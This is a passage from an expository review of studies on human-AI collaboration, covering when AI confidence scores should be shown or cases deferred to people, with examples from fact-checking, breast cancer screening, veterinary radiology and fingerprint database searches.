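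For a statement with score x, there are three options. The AI can answer "true" and be right with probability x, it can answer "false" and be right with probability 1 − x, or a person can see the score and be right with probability V(x). The designer picks the best:

best accuracy at score x = max{ V(x), x, 1 − x }

The July data give these estimates for three scores:

| Score | AI decides | Person decides, seeing the score |
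|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI on statements it scored between 33% and 69%, and worse on the rest. The AI should therefore decide statements scored 24% or 81% itself and pass those scored 57% to people.

The calculation for delegating without the score also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on how likely the statement is to be true, given what they have been told. People who know only that 55% of the statements in their queue are true should then do as well as people who see a score of 55%.

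Suppose the AI delegates equal numbers of statements scored 45% and 65%, and that V is 62% at a score of 45%, 64% at 55% and 67% at 65%. People who see the scores get 64.5% right on average, while people who know only the average score get 64% right. Disclosure adds this half a percentage point because V curves upwards. If V were a straight line, disclosure would add nothing, and if V curved downwards, hiding the scores would be better.

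The curve could bend downwards if a confident score makes people stop working. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's 2022 field experiment with recruiters, in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise one. For the fact-checkers, the estimated curve was flat in the middle and rose on both sides, and a statistical test found no evidence against an upward curve.

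### Accuracy under five policies

The September experiment tested the predictions. In this table, statements the AI decides count as zero seconds of human time, and the times are calculated by subtraction from the reported averages.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, no score | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything, score shown | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 s |
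| People decide everything, one of three scores shown | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest without scores | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest with scores | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 s |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, more often than people who saw its score and decided every case themselves. They would have done better to copy the AI on cases where it was confident, but they were more accurate than it was on uncertain ones. At a score of 50%, where the AI does no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

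The best policy gave people the uncertain statements with the AI's scores, but showing the scores contributed almost nothing to its success. Accuracy was 0.2 points higher than when people got uncertain statements without individual scores, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.44). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. The policy without scores also took a fifth less human time, mainly because it delegated a narrower range of statements (39% to 68%).

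When people had to decide every case, by contrast, the score raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. The score helped mostly on cases where the AI was confident, and automation removes those from the queue.

People who received uncertain statements "without the score" still got useful information, because their screen always showed 57%, the true share of correct statements in their queue. The galaxy participants had no figure of this kind. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would do with uncertain statements and no information at all. It also doesn't test how people react to being sent a case, because the instructions presented the five policies as five different AI fact-checkers, and the paper describes no message saying that the AI had handled other statements itself.

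### Unaided accuracy as a guide to routed cases

These results bear on the assumption in learning to defer that people are equally accurate on a case however it reaches them. In the three-score policy, participants saw 24%, 57% or 81%, the average of the range that the AI's score fell in. If the assumption held, their accuracy would have matched people's accuracy on the same statements without individual scores, which was 61% in the lowest range and 74% in the highest. It was actually 73% and 78%, close to the 73% and 79% that the V curve had predicted.

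Routing alone could change accuracy in the same way. Suppose the AI classifies every statement scored above 58% as true and sends people the rest without scores. People's unaided answers suggest that they would be right on 61.2% of these. Agarwal and colleagues predict 65.3%, because people will answer "false" more readily if they know that fewer of the remaining statements are true. They did not test this policy, and the prediction depends on someone telling reviewers the new share of true statements. The galaxy participants had to work out the share for themselves and did not adjust.

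The method's assumption was also slightly wrong. People who saw no individual scores were right on 68.9% of statements, 1.6 percentage points more than predicted. This is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people, even if they don't know the score, and a single average probability doesn't account for that.

### Less work on confident cases

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 100% than on one with a score of 50%. A confident score could make people relax, or an uncertain one could make them work harder, as Bondi and colleagues suspected their deferral message did.

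Compared with seeing no individual scores, seeing the score reduced the time people spent by 7.0 seconds on statements scored above 75% and by 4.4 seconds on those below 25%. Between 25% and 75%, it reduced the time by 1.0 second, which is indistinguishable from no change, and participants consulted outside sources slightly less often. The scores therefore saved people effort on the confident statements but did not make them work harder on the uncertain ones.

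This saving did limited harm to participants' own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right using only their own evidence. Showing them the AI's score lowered this rate by 2.7 points for statements scored below 25% and had no detectable effect in the middle range, where the best policy is to delegate to humans.

### Too much faith in their own evidence

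People who would do better by copying the AI are giving its score too little weight relative to their own judgement. They may distrust the AI or trust themselves too much. The participants' answers suggest that they trusted themselves too much. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time, and when they were certain that a statement was true, it was false 16% of the time.

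To measure both errors, Agarwal and colleagues first estimated how good people's own evidence was, using the answers they gave without individual scores. They then compared how people combined this evidence with the AI's score to the statistically best way of doing so. They did not preregister this analysis, which assumes that a score affects people's research only through the effort the study recorded.

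Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI.

A simple model shows what this does to a single decision. It describes a person's final belief as a weighted sum:

log odds of final belief = b × log odds from the AI's score + c × log odds from own evidence

If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and the two sources are calibrated and independent, Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The participants' weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence. Suppose the AI gives odds of 3 to 1 that a statement is true, and a quick search suggests odds of 1 to 2. The correct combination is 3 × ½ = 1.5, a 60% chance that the statement is true. With the participants' weights, the odds become

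3^0.8 × (½)^1.6 ≈ 0.79

or a 44% chance, so they answer "false".

The size of the second weight is not settled. In the June 2025 version, Agarwal and colleagues gave the two weights as 0.8 and 2.3 and assigned the larger one to the AI's score. That contradicts their conclusion in the same version, so they probably swapped the labels.

### Why the wildlife result looked different

Seeing the AI's prediction made the wildlife volunteers less accurate, while seeing its score helped fact-checkers or made no difference. These results conflict less than they seem to. Judging from the wildlife figures, showing a prediction starts to help once the AI is right on about 63% of the cases. In the fact-checking experiment, the scores shown with delegated statements were between 33% and 69%, so the AI would have been right on between 50% and 69% of those statements. At that accuracy, one would expect an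 effect near zero, as the experiment found.

The form of the message also matters. "AI model predicts no animal present" reads the same whether the AI is 51% or 99% sure, but with a score of 51%, people can see that the prediction is nearly worthless. The score seems to help because it accurately reflects the AI's uncertainty. Fine gradations seem unnecessary, since people who saw only three possible scores did just as well as people who saw the exact one.

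Fact-checkers could also find evidence that the AI didn't have. GPT-4o answered from memory, while participants used outside sources for more than 60% of statements. The correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The wildlife volunteers had only the photograph that the AI had already analysed, and they performed at chance on the images it got wrong. An AI's score is more useful to someone whose evidence comes from other sources.

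Even so, people's advantage on delegated cases was modest. The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points overall. In a sample of 5,000 statements it would delegate 45.5%, which makes the gain on each delegated statement about

1.6 / 0.455 ≈ 3.5 points

compared with roughly two points for wildlife volunteers who saw no message.

Both studies recruited online volunteers through Prolific, so they don't compare amateurs with experts. But the fact-checkers were a roughly representative sample of US adults, their pay depended on accuracy, and they saw the correct answer after every statement, so they could learn how far to trust the score. Their overconfidence may even have protected them from poor advice, since people who stick to their own view are harder to mislead.

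### What a better model leaves for people

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. It correctly classified 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o on the same sample. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's score, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

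The estimates involve no new participants. They reuse the curve from July 2024 and change only the scores, which rests on the doubtful assumption that people's accuracy at a given score doesn't depend on which AI produced it. A person might need only one search to settle a statement that GPT-4o scored as uncertain. Sol has already searched, so the statements it still scores as uncertain are probably hard for people too. The estimated gain of 0.4 points may therefore be too high.

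Some of the remaining errors may also come from the answer key. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official label and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Radiologists who discounted the AI

In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, radiologists estimated from chest X-rays how likely various conditions were, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them.

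In the weighted-sum model, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26. In the example above, they would arrive at a 42% chance, almost the same answer as the fact-checkers. They would reach it by discounting the AI's evidence, whereas the fact-checkers exaggerate their own.

The radiologists also counted some evidence twice, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray. Giving every prediction little weight limits the harm from this, but it also means giving little weight to the AI's warning when the radiologist has overlooked something. The fact-checkers had little of this problem because their evidence was roughly independent of the AI's.

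Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to advice. There was only one experiment with each group, so differences between the tasks could explain the contrast equally well.

The practical conclusions are similar, however. The radiologist study recommended giving most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance. The fact-checking study found that dividing claims this way works nearly as well as also showing fact-checkers the AI's score.

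### Exaggerating the score

A designer might be tempted to exaggerate a calibrated score if people give it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best exaggeration for their participants would display 100% for every score of 75% or more and 0% for every score of 32% or less. If people kept reacting to the displayed numbers as before, accuracy would be 74.7%, nearly as high as with automation.

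Once people learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the predicted 73.5% for honest scores. Exaggeration would then only remove information, since a displayed 100% could mean 76% or 99%. The researchers did not test this on anyone. Their participants saw the correct answer after every statement, so they could have learned what the exaggerated numbers meant.

### Learning when to show the AI's answer

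A system can also decide case by case whether to show its answer. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, train a rule to make this choice while a person decides every case. The rule estimates how much showing the AI's answer would reduce the risk of a human error:

value of information = P(error | answer hidden) − P(error | answer shown)

It shows the answer on the cases where this value is highest, up to a set budget, and never where the estimate is negative. Suppose people misjudge one email 30% of the time without help and 20% with it, and misjudge a harder one 45% of the time either way. A rule based on difficulty would use the budget on the harder email, where help makes no difference, while the learned rule would use it on the easier one.

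They first tested the rule on recorded answers from some people who had seen the AI's answer and others who hadn't. In one task, recognising fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without the AI's answer and 76% with it. Showing it on at most 30% of the emails, chosen by the rule, would have raised accuracy to about 81%. A rule that showed the answer whenever the case looked uncertain never beat hiding it altogether. The other task used noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, like those in Hemmer and colleagues' study, and the AI's answer was a short list of likely labels. Showing that list for every photograph raised average accuracy from 77% to 85%, and the learned rule reached about 86% at best.

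Live studies then tested the rule on 545 people, who each judged 20 emails or photographs. For some, the rule determined when the AI's answer appeared, while others could request the answer themselves, up to the same limit. On photographs, people were right 80% of the time under the rule and 77% when they could request answers (p = 0.025). On emails, they were right 82% and 83% of the time, respectively, which was not a significant difference. No group in the live studies always or never saw the answer, so the evidence that the rule beats those simpler policies comes only from recorded answers.

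People also followed the AI's answer on emails less often when it appeared without their asking (85% of the time) than when they had requested it (96%). Giacchetta and colleagues connect this with research showing that people value outcomes they choose themselves more highly. The comparison covers the same kinds of email, but random assignment only determined who was allowed to ask, and those people then chose whether to do so. People who ask for help presumably have no firm answer of their own, so they would follow the AI's answer more often anyway.

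Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, combine the decisions about routing and disclosure. Their system chooses whether to ask a person, what to show that person and how to merge the person's answer with the AI's. If r is 1 when it asks and 0 when it doesn't, and c is the cost of asking, it tries to minimise

loss = (1 − r) × error of the AI + r × (error of the merged answer + c)

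Unlike standard learning to defer, this approach accounts for how the message affects the human's answer, so the system can learn, for instance, that a bare score misleads people on one kind of case and helps on another. It can also adapt without retraining when, for example, a specialist becomes busier. Gao and colleagues evaluated it on responses from a simulator fitted to real interactions, on recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, and on house-price predictions, but did not test it with new participants.

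### Guidance in place of an answer

Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, argue that ordinary deferral gives experts no help on the hardest cases and tempts them to rely on the AI for the others. Their system instead writes text that helps experts with each case without answering it for them, and the expert always makes the decision. They evaluated the texts on medical diagnosis data, not in a trial with working doctors.

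Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, add guidance to deferral. Their language model identifies disorders from the text of medical reports and passes uncertain cases to a person, along with an explanation to help them decide. They tested this system in a pilot study.

Guidance may be harder to keep neutral than a number. A note that directs a doctor to a faint opacity in the left lung doesn't state the AI's diagnosis, but most doctors would guess it. Unlike a calibrated score, it also doesn't indicate how often such notes are right.

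## Mammograms that only the AI found suspicious

In breast cancer screening, an AI can send a mammogram to radiologists because it rates the image as suspicious, not because it is unsure. In many European programmes, two people read each mammogram, and they often disagree. If either suspects cancer, a consensus discussion or an arbiter decides whether to recall the woman for further examination. When an AI works as an additional reader, these discussions also cover mammograms that the AI flagged but both radiologists considered normal.

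### The consensus discussions in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram without seeing each other's results. If any of the three found a mammogram abnormal, two radiologists discussed it, though not necessarily the two who had first read it. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience.

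The discussants saw all of the AI's output: a score for the whole examination, and an outline and score for each suspicious region. So they could tell whether the AI had flagged the case. The researchers assume the discussants also knew when two colleagues had found nothing.

A later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, covers 54,991 of the women and separates the outcomes by who or what flagged the mammogram.

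| Flagged by | Cases discussed | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The discussants recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the case as when only the AI had, but the women they recalled after an AI flag were six times as likely to have cancer. When two of the three readers had flagged the case, the discussants also recalled women more often if both were radiologists than if one was the AI, but the women they recalled after two radiologists' flags were a tenth as likely to have cancer.

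### How much discounting is justified

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the discussants were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Bayes' rule justifies giving the AI's flag somewhat less weight in such cases. In the full trial, 246 of the 3,162 women whom the AI flagged had cancer, or 7.8%. Of the 1,898 flagged women whom both radiologists had cleared, 19 had cancer, or 1.0%. A discussant who treated every AI flag as a 7.8% risk would greatly overestimate the risk for these women.

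But a flag from only one radiologist should be trusted less too, since another radiologist and the AI have both cleared the woman. Those flags led to 9 cancer diagnoses in 1,858 cases, or 0.5%. Flags from the AI alone led to about twice as many diagnoses per case, even though far fewer of those women were examined further. With only 19 and 9 cancers, chance could explain the difference, but these results give no sign that a flag from the AI alone should be trusted less than one from a single radiologist.

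The discussants also seem to have given little weight to the AI's low scores. Of the women they recalled, 46% had a mammogram that the AI considered normal. Only 2.9% of those women had cancer, compared with 30% of the recalled women whom the AI had flagged. The discussants' apparent distrust of the AI's flags could therefore be partly a readiness to recall whenever a colleague was worried.

### The same pattern without distrust

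A low recall rate with a high cancer yield does not prove that anyone discounted the AI. Suppose the discussants recall every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 3%, whoever flagged her, and judge these chances perfectly. Consider two queues of 1,000 cases:

- In the AI's queue, 950 cases have a 0.1% chance of cancer and 50 have a 20% chance.
- In the radiologists' queue, 850 cases have a 0.1% chance and 150 have a 4% chance.

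The discussants recall 5% of the first queue and find cancer in 20% of those women. They recall 15% of the second and find cancer in 4%. These figures resemble the Stockholm ones, although the discussants applied the same rule to both queues. A double standard would show up in the cancer rate among borderline cases, those that the discussants only just recalled or only just dismissed, but not in the average among all recalled women.

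The cases in the AI's queue might well divide this sharply. Some cancers are easy to see once somebody points to them, and the AI outlined the right place in all 19 cancers that only it had flagged in Stockholm. Many other AI flags have an obvious benign explanation. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues classified 304 false marks by a different AI in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026). They found large calcium deposits in 33 and only normal breast tissue in 23. A radiologist can dismiss such marks quickly and with good reason.

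Radiologists probably notice most lesions that the AI scores very high, so the cases flagged by the AI alone are likely to have lower scores on average. The discussants saw those scores and may also have dismissed many of the flags because the AI rated them as borderline.

The hospital assigned whoever was available to the discussion, so a radiologist who had flagged a mammogram sometimes helped decide about it and could explain the concern. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the people discussing it had just the outline and the scores.

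### Extra readers in other programmes

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a German test of the same kind of workflow, with different software and 15,356 women. The software rated each examination from 1 to 10, and those rated 10 went to a consensus meeting between the two readers and a programme director. The AI's results were visible at the meeting but not during the first reading.

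Subtracting the totals for different combinations of readers gives the results by who raised the flag. The table shows these results next to those from Stockholm and combines all flags raised only by radiologists.

| Flagged by | Stockholm: recalled | Stockholm: cancer among recalled | Germany: recalled | Germany: cancer among recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 17% (149 of 861) | 6.7% (10 of 149) |
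| Radiologists only | 25% | 2.9% | 40% (414 of 1,041) | 3.1% (13 of 414) |
| AI and radiologists | 58% | 31% | 76% (275 of 362) | 33% (92 of 275) |

The order is the same in both countries, but the contrast is weaker in Germany, where the difference in yield between AI-only and human-only flags could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06 by a simple test). Both kinds of flag led to a cancer diagnosis in 1.2% of the cases discussed, but the German meeting recalled women less than half as often when only the AI had flagged them.

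Cancer yield also doesn't show which kinds of cancer the discussions find. Nine of the ten cancers that only the German software flagged were invasive, and all nine were of a low-risk subtype that usually grows slowly. Lehnen and colleagues note that this may raise concerns about overdiagnosis, which means detecting cancers that would never have harmed the patient. They also acknowledge that the AI's score may have biased the decisions at the meeting.

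Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, sent a case to a single radiologist instead of a consensus discussion if the AI had flagged it but both original radiologists had decided against a recall. According to Lehnen and colleagues' summary, cancer detection rose by 7% relative to ordinary double reading.

The reviewer can infer from a case's place in the separate queue that the AI flagged it and two colleagues did not. Few of these flags lead to cancer, so the reviewer may miss more of the cancers among them, as in the prevalence effect. In a consensus discussion, AI-only flags are mixed in with cases that a colleague found worrying, so the discussants can compare the two directly.

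Reviewers can dismiss nearly all the mammograms that only the AI flagged. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a study of nearly 10,000 mammograms in which an AI served as a third reader. The AI flagged 1,135 cases that the radiologists had not. The radiologists recalled one of these women, who did not have cancer, so the AI detected no additional cancers.

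That conclusion is partly circular. A screening programme confirms a cancer by examining the woman further, so a cancer that only the AI flagged can't count in its favour if nobody recalls her. If these flags had been as informative as those in Stockholm, about 11 of the 1,135 women would have had a cancer that further examination could confirm. Perhaps this AI was much worse, since it flagged more than a tenth of all the mammograms on its own, or perhaps the radiologists dismissed some real cancers. Only later diagnoses could show which explanation is right.

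### Hiding who read the mammogram first

The consensus studies can't separate the effect of a flag's source from the differences between the cases. Sossavi and colleagues came closer by controlling what radiologists knew about the source. Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist and whether the second reader would learn which it was. All marks appeared as identical boxes, so their style didn't reveal the source.

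The second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). The abstract attributes this difference to learning that the first reader was an AI, but the results section gives the same figures for all cases in which the first reader was disclosed, whether human or AI. The figures therefore show that disclosing the first reader led to more corrections, but not that the "AI" label in particular did.

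In a separate analysis of first readings that were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. The researchers interpret this as greater scrutiny of AI opinions. However, the source was not disclosed in half of these cases, and the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. The second readers rejected 63% of its marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on benign lumps. Separating these two explanations would require checking whether the AI's advantage was larger when its identity was disclosed.

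More scrutiny also led the second readers to dismiss 13 correct AI marks, but knowing the source made their final decisions more accurate overall. Cancer was far more common in this experiment than in real screening, so the balance between correctly and wrongly dismissed marks could differ in a screening clinic.

### Cancers that appeared later

If discussants dismiss AI flags for good reasons, those women should rarely develop cancer afterwards. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for cancers that a reader had flagged and the discussion had dismissed. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could check this immediately because they used old mammograms from two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up.

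They compared two ways of screening 45,602 women. One used the original two readers' recorded decisions. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google. For the study, 22 readers worked in pairs as arbiters on the cases that needed a further decision, and their decisions did not affect any patients. One centre sent them only disagreements, and the other sent them every case that either reader had marked for recall. The arbiters evidently saw the AI's assessment, because they rated how satisfied they were with it.

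The follow-up revealed two kinds of cancer that the original screening had missed. Interval cancers cause symptoms before the next appointment, and next-round cancers show up at the next screening three years later. The share that each method caught before and after arbitration was as follows:

| | Interval cancers before | Interval cancers after | Next-round cancers before | Next-round cancers after |
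|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| One human reader and the AI | 32.4% | 8.8% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI more than doubled the share of future cancers that reached the arbiters, but the arbiters dismissed about three quarters of them, so the AI's potential gain almost disappeared. They also dismissed about 60% of the future cancers that reached them from two human readers, so they overlooked early cancers without AI flags too, though somewhat less often.

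When the AI was one of the two readers, about 2.3% of the women whose flags the arbiters dismissed later had an interval or next-round cancer, according to estimates from the reported sensitivities and specificities. When both readers were human, the figure was about 1.3%. Among women whom neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged, it was 0.6%. Women with dismissed flags therefore still had a higher risk of cancer than unflagged women, and the difference was somewhat larger when the AI was one of the readers. These estimates include flags raised by the first human reader, so they do not give the risk for AI-only flags.

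This does not mean the arbiters should have recalled all these women. Recalling them all would have more than tripled the number of recalls. And a flag on a mammogram taken three years before a diagnosis does not show that a radiologist could have found the cancer at the time.

The location of the AI's marks helps with this question. Warren and colleagues examined 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged and the arbiters had decided not to recall. The cancers consisted of 13 that the original screening had found, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. For 84 of the women, experts had recorded where the cancer was:

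- In 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas.
- In 4, who had more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it had marked the wrong place.

In the last group, 43% of the women, the arbiters were probably right that the marked area was harmless. A recall might still have revealed the cancer, but only if the further examination had gone beyond that area. The first group is the best evidence that the arbiters discounted the AI's marks too heavily, since they rejected a single, correctly placed mark. Even in that group, the cancer may have been too faint at the time to justify a recall.

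Earlier mammograms seem to have contributed to these decisions. They were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cases, compared with 51% of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. When earlier images were available, the arbiters said they had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases and 60% of all arbitrated cases. A shadow that has looked the same for years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also change little in that time.

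### Showing the AI's findings after a provisional judgement

The screening programmes in Stockholm and Germany hid the AI's output until the first readers had made their own assessments. This protects the readers' independence, but it may also make them less willing to accept the AI's findings when they see them. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this delay with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars.

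The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI displayed a confidence score for each finding and put a red triangle next to those it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the output and could revise them. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the image had reported it. By this standard, 7% of the possible findings were present, and the AI flagged 11%.

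When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it later. The difference is small, and the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test). Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off is a more sensitive test. A finding that the AI rates at 59% is almost as likely to be present as one it rates at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. If radiologists report findings rated at 61% much more often, they are probably reacting to the triangle itself.

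The estimated jump at the cut-off was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 11 for those who saw it later (p < 0.01). The triangle can't fully explain the second jump, because those radiologists revised too few answers. Findings just above the cut-off may have been easier to see for other reasons. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore a better estimate of how much more an immediate flag influenced radiologists than a delayed one did.

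Radiologists who had made a provisional judgement hardly ever changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. In 47 of these revisions, they added a finding that only the AI had initially flagged. The reported rates suggest there were about 450 such flags, so the radiologists accepted roughly one in ten. These cases resembled a consensus discussion about an AI-only flag, except that the same person had given the earlier negative reading.

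The AI was more accurate than either group, so they would have gained by agreeing with it more often. But an early flag also pulled people towards the AI's mistakes. On the findings where the researchers expected the least disagreement among experts, accuracy was:

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

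Showing the AI's output immediately, rather than after a delay, raised accuracy by two points on findings where the AI was right and lowered it by four points where the AI was wrong. Immediate output would therefore help overall if the AI was right on more than two thirds of findings, and this AI was right on 94%. Overall accuracy was 91% with immediate output and 90% with delayed output, but the study was too small to establish a difference of that size.

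Early flags mainly influenced how radiologists handled less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate medical care, radiologists reported 67% of the AI's flags when shown them from the start and 65% when shown them later. For less serious findings, they reported 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may put more effort into critical diagnoses and rely less on the triangle. They sorted the findings this way only after seeing the results, so the contrast needs confirmation. If it holds, radiologists might anchor less on the AI's flag for a suspected cancer than these averages suggest.

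Delaying the output made little difference to reading time, which averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. But it seemed to make radiologists value the AI less. They called it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the group that saw it immediately (p = 0.11), and gave it lower ratings for speed and confidence. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start asked for a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group.

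In a consensus discussion, unlike in this experiment, other people can make the second decision. Reluctance to reverse one's own judgement can't explain the low recall rate in Stockholm in cases where neither discussant had read the mammogram before. In Germany, the first readers took part in the meeting, yet a larger share of the women whom only the AI had flagged were recalled. The programmes also differed in software, cut-offs and general readiness to recall, so this comparison can't show whether bringing in new people helps. A direct test would randomly send AI-only flags either back to the radiologists who had cleared the images or to two others, with both groups seeing the same scores and outlines.

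## Fingerprint examiners and the order of a computer's candidate list

Unlike a radiologist reviewing one mammogram that an AI flagged, a fingerprint examiner who searches a police database gets a list of candidates. The computer sorts them by how similar it rates each one to a mark from a crime scene, so the order shows which candidate it rated highest even if the screen shows no scores.

### From a mark to a ranked list

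*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how a search works in an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). An examiner first decides whether the mark is good enough to search, then uploads it. The software finds the points where a ridge ends or splits and maps their relative positions, and the examiner can correct the map by hand. A fully rolled fingerprint has 40 to 100 such points, but crime-scene marks are partial and often distorted.

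The system then searches the database for prints with similar maps and lists the best candidates, usually with a similarity score for each. The examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the mark by eye. Each comparison ends in an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different finger) or an inconclusive result.

A candidate's rank shows most of what its score would, except the size of the gaps between candidates' scores. *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors*, a 2012 report by an expert working group, published by the US standards agency NIST, describes how examiners use rank and score. Many never look beyond the fifth or tenth candidate, sometimes because of laboratory policy. Some apply a cut-off to the score, and others look for a candidate that scores far above the next one. Still others compare every candidate and ignore both rank and score.

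### How much a rank is worth

Gibb and Riemen warn that if a system is accurate and 95% of hits appear in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. If that figure is right, and an office runs 1,000 searches with 20 candidates each, of which 300 lists contain the true match, then 285 matches are in first place and 15 are among the other 19,000 candidates. A first-place candidate has a 28.5% chance of being the match, and a lower one has a chance of about 1 in 1,270.

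Examiners who have learned this from experience are right to think the twelfth candidate is unlikely to match. That expectation does harm in the 15 searches where the computer ranked the correct finger too low. The match is then a very rare target, and people searching luggage and mammograms often miss such targets.

Examiners can also count the same evidence twice, since the resemblance they see is largely what made the computer rank the print first.

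### Moving the true match

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) moved the true match up and down the candidate list to test whether a candidate's position affects examiners. They published the main experiment with Fraser-Mackenzie and Walajtys in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2012.

The participants were 23 working examiners, 11 of them certified by their professional association. Each received 160 marks of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. That made 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The examiners made these comparisons through their usual remote-working software as part of normal casework, without knowing they were in a study. They had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match.

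The researchers prepared five versions of the list for each mark and distributed them at random among the examiners. One version had no match, and the others had the match first, near the top (second or third), low (eighth or fifteenth) or last. About half of the lists contained a match. The reported percentages imply that it was first on 920 lists and in each of the other three placements on 304, so first was still the most likely place for a match, though probably less likely than the examiners were used to.

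### Time spent on the match

Examiners spent significantly longer on the match when it was first on the list than when it was anywhere else, even in last place, where the recorded time also included the clicks needed to submit the list. Dror and Wertheim conclude that position changes how examiners compare prints, perhaps because they think lower candidates are less likely to match.

They don't discuss a more mundane explanation. An examiner who opens a new list has to study the mark itself, and the software may have counted that time towards the first comparison. Distributing the lists at random wouldn't remove this effect, because examiners would still start with the candidate in first place. A later experiment with new marks complicates both explanations, since it found no significant effect of position on the time spent on the match (p = 0.30).

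### Missed matches

The researchers counted a match as missed if the examiner called it an exclusion or inconclusive.

| Position of the match | Lists | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 304 | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 304 | 31.3% |
| Last | 304 | 26.3% |

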